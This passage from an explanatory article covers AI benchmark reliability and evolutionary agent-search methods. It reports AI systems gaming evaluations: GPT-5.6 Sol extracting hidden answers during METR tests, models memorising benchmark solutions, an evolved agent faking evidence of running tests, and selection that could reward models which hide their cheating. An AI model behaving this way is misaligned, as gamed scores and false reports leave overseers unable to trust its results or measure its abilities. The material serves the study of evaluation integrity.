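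On a real leaderboard the overstatement is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the overstatement in a comparison of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. They draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, rank the models again on these tasks and record how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. After 5,000 draws, they average the excess and scale it down to match 500 tasks.

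The two models that shared the lead scored 79.2 per cent, but the method estimates their true level at 78.3. That difference of 0.9 points is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025. In the random draws, the two leaders each came first about 30 per cent of the time and the third-placed model 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a leading group whose order cannot be determined from the data.

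The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. The luck that put it first does not carry over, so the lucky agent in the example should score about 50 per cent on a second set of 500. When fresh tasks are unavailable, developers can use a statistical correction, such as the one by Xu and colleagues or the "zoom correction" proposed in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024). Corrections leave some error. When Xu and colleagues chose leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, their correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

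New test tasks give an unbiased measure of an agent's performance only until someone uses the results to select agents. If a developer retests the top five agents on new tasks and copies the best one, luck tends to inflate the winner's score again. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

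Automated search makes this harder, because a search program tests many candidates on the same examples and uses the results to write new candidates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect on new tasks if the same search were run again and its result deployed. Once the search has finished and the shortlist is fixed, their method repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In tests with eleven models on exam-style questions, using this method instead of reporting the winner's own score could change whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

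### Goodhart's law

Testing on fresh tasks removes the effect of luck, but not a lasting difference between the score and what the developer wants. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it to select or reward.

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its usefulness plus a bonus for padding, because the judge mistakes length for care. Across variants, the standard deviation is 4 points for usefulness and 3 for the bonus. If the two are unrelated and follow bell curves, the score has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and usefulness accounts for 16/25 of its variance. Usefulness also accounts, on average, for 16/25 of the winning variant's lead over the others.

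| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Part due to usefulness | Part due to padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

Stronger selection still yields a more useful variant here, but the gap between score and usefulness doubles. A retest with new questions would not close the gap, because the winner would pad those answers too. Copies also inherit the tendency to pad, unlike luck, so padding becomes more common in the population.

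Selection can also push a variant into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case, although it also calls this error "winner's curse". A straight-line model predicts a treatment's outcome from its level, which ranges from 0 to 1. The model predicts past outcomes accurately, but because its line keeps rising, it recommends the highest level, where the real outcome is zero. Testing the model on held-out data does not expose the error, because those data are spread over all levels and the model is inaccurate only near the one it recommends.

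In other cases the proxy accompanies the goal but does not cause it. Agents that run a project's tests may also repair more bugs, because careful instructions lead to both. A developer who selected agents by the number of tests they ran might end up with agents that run tests constantly and repair no more bugs than before. Finally, an agent or its maker may try to raise the score itself, for example by learning the answers to a public test.

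### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty test can favour a model that has seen the answers. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets the issue's description and the project's code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

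OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the company found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers only one of three issues that the project's developers had fixed together, but the tests check all three.

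A model can pass such tests by remembering the original repair. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly stated that the parameter came from a later release of the software.

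The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without prior knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6 per cent, and the record at the time was 80.9. A developer choosing among the leaders could easily have picked the one that had memorized the most answers. The correction by Xu and colleagues removes only the effect of luck, so it does not solve this problem. The audit covered only problems that were hard for a strong model, so its fault rate does not apply to the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

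OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of tasks overall are broken.

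Some of the faults make the test too hard, as in the older benchmark, and others make it too easy because the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. Excessive ease was the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. Even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 72.6 per cent of the benchmark is sound, so a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these passes may reflect skill, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them from lucky guesses, remembered answers and incomplete repairs.

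OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read them. But its examples come from public code, and outsiders can check them.

### How METR counts cheating

Even with a sound set of tasks, the developer must still decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and got three very different results from the same attempts.

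| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, though it notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

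Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos under the standard rule. If cheating counted as success, Sol would have come far ahead of both. A company choosing a coding agent wants honest repairs, so it has good reason to use the standard rule. The rule is less suited to judging how dangerous a model could be, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it may lack. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

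METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The standard rule also penalises only the cheating that METR detects. If a developer selected variants by this rule, a variant that hid its cheating would outscore one that cheated openly, and copies of it would hide their cheating too. METR raises a related concern that future models may show fewer bad tendencies because they have learned to evade detection.

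### One model under two scaffolds

Benchmark scores usually appear under the name of a model, although the thing tested is a model inside a scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, published results for the same model with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

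| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Changing the scaffold made far more difference than changing the effort. Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best effort setting also depends on the measure. In the Provider Adapter, high effort gives the best score, but maximum effort gives more points per $1,000 (about 5.7, against 5.3).

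OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game afresh after every move. ARC Prize answers that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

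Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The choice of harness can also change rankings. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on the Standard harness, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it. If that is true, Astra and Opus 5 perform almost equally when each has a suitable harness.

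ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of result. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a buyer who plans to run Astra in OpenAI's scaffold, and the Standard score to a customer who connects to Astra from a simple scaffold that keeps only the model's own notes. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that five of OpenAI's own launch figures changed after publication, including Astra's rate of invented answers, which went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back.

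### Elo ratings and cycles

Relative ratings need no task with a correct answer, only contests with winners. The most common system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each agent i a rating rᵢ and predicts the probability that i beats j from the difference between their ratings:

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After a contest, the winner takes points from the loser:

rᵢ(new) = rᵢ + K(S − pᵢⱼ)

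Here S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K, often 32, sets the size of the step. An agent rated 1600 has a predicted 76 per cent chance against one rated 1400. With K at 32, it gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction in another form. It gives each agent a strength sᵢ = 10^(rᵢ/400) and sets pᵢⱼ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Analysts usually fit these strengths to all the results at once. Elo's step-by-step updates depend on the order of the contests, so *Style Over Substance* (2023), which applies Elo to language models, repeats the calculation 10,000 times with the contests in random order.

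Both forms assume that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C even more often. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their equal ratings correctly reflect their equal average results, but the formula then predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning in every match, when the actual chance is 99 or 1 per cent.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a cycle among real programs for the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 per cent of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60 per cent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each agent extra numbers that describe its place in such cycles, and the extended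 ratings predicted all three favourites correctly.

Entering copies of an agent can also distort the Elo ratings of other agents, even though the agents themselves haven't changed. Suppose someone enters agent C twice in the three-agent cycle. B now has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A has two that it nearly always loses to. If every pair plays equally often, B's rating settles about 90 points above the average and A's about 90 below. The Elo formula then gives B a 74 per cent chance of beating A, although A beats B 99 per cent of the time.

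A program that breeds agents produces such copies even when no one is trying to cheat. When C multiplies, B's rating rises, so a developer who copies the top-rated agent will choose B next, and once B is common, A's rating will rise. A high rating therefore means that the agent suits the current population. Benchmarks that average over tasks have the same problem, because if two hundred tasks test one skill, that skill dominates the average.

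### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings. In a hypothetical game, two players each choose a team, defined by a probability for each agent. The payoff is the average log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that an agent from one team beats an agent from the other. An equilibrium is a team that no other team can beat on average. There may be several, so the method uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against this team.

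In the three-agent cycle, each agent has a probability of 1/3 in the equilibrium team and a rating of 0. If there are two copies of C, they split C's third, so the probabilities become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and all the ratings stay at 0. If one agent beats all the others, the team consists of that agent alone, and the others' ratings measure how well they do against it.

The method also works for agents and tasks, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human player, and 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had averaged better than humans in earlier studies because the collection included too many games that suited the programs.

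Nash averaging gives up some useful properties in return. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out, a few tasks may decide the ratings no matter how many results are available. A developer also can't make a task count for more by repeating it, even if users face that task every day. And in one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, an arbitrarily small change in the results moves an agent from a tie for first place to a rating of about −1.5. Noise could therefore change which agents are copied by a program that relies on these ratings.

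α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in *α-Rank* (2019), rates strategies by simulating evolution. In its simplest form, everyone in a population uses the same strategy until a mutant with another strategy appears. The mutant either dies out or takes over, and it is more likely to take over if it does well against the current strategy. The number α sets how strongly success matters. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Because any mutant has some chance of taking over, the chain has a single long-run distribution, and a strategy's rating is the share of time that the population spends with it. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) interprets this share as a measure of how well a strategy resists invasion.

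In the three-agent cycle, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B, so each has a share of one third. If C appears twice, two kinds of mutant can replace a population of A, so it is replaced twice as fast. When α is large and all mutants are equally likely, the shares become 20 per cent for A, 40 for B and 20 for each copy of C, which puts B first. This ranking is sensible if the copies really arrive as separate challengers, but misleading if somebody has entered the same agent twice.

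### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Comparing language models involves at least three choices, one for the prompt and one for each of the two models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore add a third player to the game. One player picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model, and a "rebel" picks a model to challenge it. The king and the rebel each gain when a judge prefers their own model's answer. The prompt player gains when the judge sees a clear difference, whichever model is better. The rebel receives the worst possible payoff if it picks the same model as the king, which keeps the two from both choosing the strongest model.

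The method finds an equilibrium of this game, using a measure of evenness that treats identical choices as one. A model's rating is how much the king's expected payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other players kept to the equilibrium. Prompts that separate strong models count most, and copying a prompt does not give it more weight.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts and 17 models by adding copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen sharply by the time they had added 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. Its first place should be treated with some caution because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model may prefer its own answers. Their method protects against repeated prompts but not against a biased judge. It also guarantees nothing when the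 added prompts are similar rather than identical, although the rankings changed only gradually when they tested this.

They also simulated developers repeatedly building models to top the ratings. Each simulated model had a level in several separate skills, and each prompt called for some mixture of them. In every round, the program added a new model that received the highest rating so far. Under Elo, the models became increasingly specialised. A model's Elo rating reflects its average performance over the prompts, so the quickest way to raise it was to improve the skill that most prompts needed. The specialisation became stronger when the program also added the prompts that best separated the existing models, since these tested the same skill again. Under the equilibrium ratings, successive models improved in different skills.

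## Search methods that breed models and agents

Evolutionary search generates variants, scores them, selects parents for the next variants, and repeats until time or money runs out. Older genetic algorithms made random edits, while in most recent systems a language model writes the edits, often after reading a record of what went wrong. The outcome also depends heavily on how the program selects parents and which variants it keeps.

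### Three ways to select parents

Suppose five agents score 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. Truncation selection breeds only from the agents with the highest scores, such as the top two in equal shares. Tournament selection draws a few agents at random, such as two, and the one with the higher score becomes a parent. Fitness-proportional selection gives each agent a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the total score, so the best agent's chance is 60/200, or 30 per cent.

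| Score | Truncation (top two) | Tournament of two | Fitness-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average score of the parents | 55 | 50 | 45 |

The tournament column comes from counting pairs. Five agents form ten pairs, and the best agent wins all four of its pairs. The group's average score is 40, so the selection term of the Price equation is 15 points under truncation, 10 under the tournament and 5 under fitness-proportional selection. A developer can strengthen tournament selection by drawing more agents for each tournament. With tournaments of three, the chances become 60, 30, 10, 0 and 0 per cent.

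Fitness-proportional selection depends on the scale of the scores. If a new scoring rule adds 100 points to every agent, the best agent's chance falls to 160/700 (23 per cent) and the worst agent's rises to 17 per cent, so selection barely favours the better agents. The other two methods use only the order of the scores, so the extra points don't affect them. However, they treat a one-point lead, which may be luck, the same as a thirty-point lead.

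### How strong selection destroys diversity

Suppose that in a population of 100 different agents, one scores 51 and the others score 50, and that all copies are exact. If the developer keeps the top ten and copies each ten times, the leader's share rises from 1 to 10 per cent in the first round and to 100 per cent in the second. In tournaments of two, the leader wins whenever it is drawn, so if its share is x, its expected share in the next round is 1 − (1 − x)². Its share grows to about 99 per cent in nine rounds, unless chance eliminates it early. Under fitness-proportional selection, a 2 per cent advantage would take about 460 rounds to produce the same share, and in a population this small, chance would probably eliminate the leader long before then.

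Once all agents are the same, every new variant is an edit of one design, so the search can reach only designs a few edits away. If every small change to that design makes it worse, the search is stuck, even if a much better design exists. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses evolution to find better search-engine algorithms, warns that always altering the best candidate would quickly make the search stagnate.

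MAP-Elites avoids this problem by letting variants compete only with similar ones. The developer chooses a few features that describe a variant and divides their range into cells. RankEvolve, for example, uses the length of a program's code and how much its text differs from the rest of the population. Each cell holds one program, and a new program is added only if the cell is empty or the new program scores higher than the one already there.

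Suppose the grid has three cells, for short, medium and long programs. The short cell holds a program that scores 40, the medium cell holds one that scores 62, and the long cell is empty. The archive rejects a new medium program that scores 61, although it would be the second best overall, because the program already in that cell scores higher. It accepts a long program that scores 35, although that would be the lowest score in the archive, because the long cell is empty. *GAE* (2026) gives the usual measure of such an archive, the QD-score (for "quality-diversity"), which is the sum of the scores in all occupied cells. Adding the long program raises it from 102 to 137. The QD-score can never fall, because the archive replaces a program only with a higher-scoring one.

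That guarantee applies only to the recorded scores. When tests are noisy, each cell tends to keep the program with the luckiest result, and a program with an inflated score stays until another scores higher. The choice of features also affects which programs the archive keeps. An archive that sorts programs by length preserves both long and short ones, but it may lose a program that uses a different method if a higher-scoring program has the same length.

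Another way to preserve diversity is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives typical settings of up to 25 programs on five islands, with migration to neighbouring islands every 25 rounds. A design that dominates one island can then take over the others only slowly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared no migration, migration between neighbouring islands, and migration between all islands. Migration was important for the best results, but too much reduced diversity.

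### Breeding weights, merges and prompts

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies selection to neural networks while they are still training. Gradient descent depends on settings that it doesn't learn, such as the step size η. Developers used to try several fixed values in separate runs and keep the best run. In population-based training, the runs proceed in parallel and the program compares them at intervals. It might replace the weights and settings of a run in the bottom fifth with those of a run in the top fifth. The program then perturbs the copied settings, for instance by multiplying η by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

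A weak run that copies a stronger run's weights loses its own progress but gains everything the stronger run has learned. Only the settings vary, and they can change at every copying, so the winning lineage may have trained with large steps at first and small ones later, which no run with a fixed step size could do. But the method compares runs only on current performance, so it may discard a run with small steps that would have finished first, because it was behind early on.

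Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published a method in 2024 for breeding new models by merging trained ones. The search varies the recipe for the merge and keeps recipes whose merged models score well. Some recipes set how much each parent contributes to the weights of each layer. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, taking 75 per cent from the first and 25 per cent from the second gives 0.3. Other recipes set the route that data takes through layers from different parents. The merged models inherit their parents' trained weights, and merging involves no gradient descent.

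Google DeepMind's Promptbreeder (2023) breeds prompts without changing the model's weights. Each member of its population contains a task prompt, which tells a model how to approach a problem, and a mutation prompt, which tells a model how to rewrite the task prompt. The program uses tournament selection. It draws two members, tests both on a sample of problems, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Promptbreeder also rewrites some of the mutation prompts, so the way it varies task prompts evolves too.

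### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine breeds whole coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines*. That program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice, so their system tests each change on coding problems instead.

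The search begins with one agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running commands and a simple editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive. OpenAI's model o1 reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, phrased like a request to a software engineer. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, producing a child that inherits the parent's scaffold with the new feature added.

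Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the search tests in stages. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. Those that can (only 51 per cent in the SWE-bench run) then attempt 50 more. If an agent solves over 40 per cent of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, so that the agents that might be the best get the most accurate scores.

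The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, however low its score. The chance of an agent i becoming a parent depends on its success rate αᵢ and on nᵢ, the number of its children that can edit code:

sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1/(1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ/Σⱼsⱼhⱼ

The first line turns the success rate into a number between 0 and 1 that rises most steeply around 50 per cent. The second gives a bonus to agents with few children. The third multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products across the archive, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The search excludes agents with perfect scores because they cannot score any higher on the test.

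Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine working children, while agent B solves 30 per cent and has none. For A, s is 0.5 and h is 1/10, so the product is 0.05. For B, s is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.119, and h is 1, so the product is 0.119. If the archive contains only these two agents, the probability that the search picks B is 0.119/0.169, or about 70 per cent. Before A had any children, the search would have picked A 81 per cent of the time. When A has three children, the search is almost equally likely to pick either agent.

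The formula thus favors agents with high scores and, increasingly, those with few children. But because n counts only working children, a parent whose children are all broken keeps its full bonus, and the search continues to sample it. The formula also leaves out how well the working children score.

### What the archive and self-modification contributed

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On a subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. One has no archive and always alters the latest working agent. In another, the first agent makes all the changes, so improvements in coding skill don't improve later changes. The third, a greedy version, always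 picks the highest scorer as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change affected every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. The archive also kept agents that scored lower than their parents but later had better descendants, and two of these are in the line of descent leading to the best SWE-bench agent. Self-modification mattered less than the archive, since a version in which the first agent made all the changes still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench.

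These comparisons are less conclusive than they look in the table. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions. The best agent's Polyglot score also dropped from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the first agent's stayed at about 14. This shows the winner's curse, or a fit to the particular tasks used for selection.

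The agents gained an editor that displays selected lines and replaces specific strings. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one. Some of these changes made the agents more expensive to run, so part of the gain in success rate came from spending more on each task.

Most of the improvements also helped in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent using the same model. The improvements in the best Polyglot agent carried over much less. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8 per cent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 35.6 per cent for the first agent.

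When o1 diagnosed a failure on SWE-bench, its prompt included the benchmark's hidden tests, so a proposal could have put answers into an agent's code and undermined all the scores. Zhang and colleagues checked the records and changes by hand and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment, however, an agent faked evidence that it had run tests.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that codes well is not necessarily good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that search methods use to pick parents with the best success rate that each parent's descendants later achieved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores for agents predicted their descendants' success fairly weakly, with a correlation of 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

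The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It pools the test results of the entire clade:

estimated promise of agent a = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 4 of 30, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 18 of 30. The estimate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, for A and 22/40, or 55 per cent, for B. A search that relied on individual scores would choose A as a parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. Like the lineage exponent in Harris's model, the estimate can be high even for a mediocre agent.

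The pooled result is an average, but a developer wants the best agent in the clade. The search reduces this mismatch by testing strong agents more often, so that they count for more in the average. To choose a parent, it draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, can pick an agent whose clade doesn't have the highest estimate, and it gives clades with few tests a chance because their plausible ranges are wide. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, and the search concentrates on the most promising clades.

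The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent through a fixed batch of tests, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead runs one test at a time, on whichever agent seems most worth testing. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, is at least the number of agents in the archive. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. At the end, it rates each agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate, so an agent that passed all three of its tests doesn't beat one that passed 50 of 60.

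Wang and colleagues ran three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. In the third, SICA, the best agent so far makes the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

| System | SWE-bench subset (start: 40.0%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset (start: 20.3%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
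| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The table also provides outside confirmation that the older Darwin Gödel Machine improves agents. Its gains of 13.3 and 6.8 points were much smaller than the 30 and 24 in the original experiments, but the models, budgets and starting scores were different. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds better agents is weak, because its winning agent solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's on each benchmark. The reduction in computing time is clearer, and part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel without waiting for a batch to finish.

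The correlations support scoring by clade more strongly, but not uniformly. When Wang and colleagues weighted agents by their number of tests, the pooled estimate correlated with the descendants' best result at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the resulting agent "human-level", meaning that it matches the best agents designed by people. They also tested it on the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that are not in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini it solved 40.1 per cent, while SWE-agent, the leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6 per cent with the same model. The difference is one task, which supports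 the claim that the agent matches SWE-agent but is too small to show that it is better.

### Programs as the population

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that breeds programs to solve a particular problem. The language models that write the programs stay the same throughout. A better program for multiplying matrices helps the language model write the next one only as an example in its prompt, whereas a better coding agent may itself write better successors.

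To use AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns its score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which the system samples earlier programs from a database, includes them in prompts, and has language models propose changes. The evaluator scores the results, and only the highest-ranked correct programs return to the database. Google Cloud now offers the system for scheduling and other problems that involve searching huge numbers of combinations, and the customer sets the fitness criterion, according to its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

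This approach works best when a computer can check exactly what the user wants. For example, DAIR.AI's summary of *AlphaEvolve* describes a method the system found for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. A program can verify that the new method is correct and count its multiplications. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic, which means it gives a given program the same score every time, so no program can rank first because of a lucky test.

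An exact evaluator can still contain mistakes that programs exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads a program's code after the evaluator has scored it and rejects the program if it exploits such a mistake. Otherwise, the exploit would enter the database, and the language models would receive it as an example to build on.

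*ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the original AlphaEvolve publication mentions MAP-Elites and islands as inspirations for the database but gives no further details, so outsiders have had to reconstruct this part of the system. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, combines the two by giving every island its own MAP-Elites grid. Results from CodeEvolve, another open system, support this choice, since it surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on some mathematical problems only when it used MAP-Elites.

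*AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Each island has a persistent agent, rather than a model that handles each prompt separately, and the agent can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program. It might measure which part of a program is slow and then change only that part. The evaluator scores only submitted programs, so an agent can investigate a poor idea without adding it to the population. The system keeps every submission and, for each island, a grid with ten divisions per feature.

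### Successors that change how agents vary

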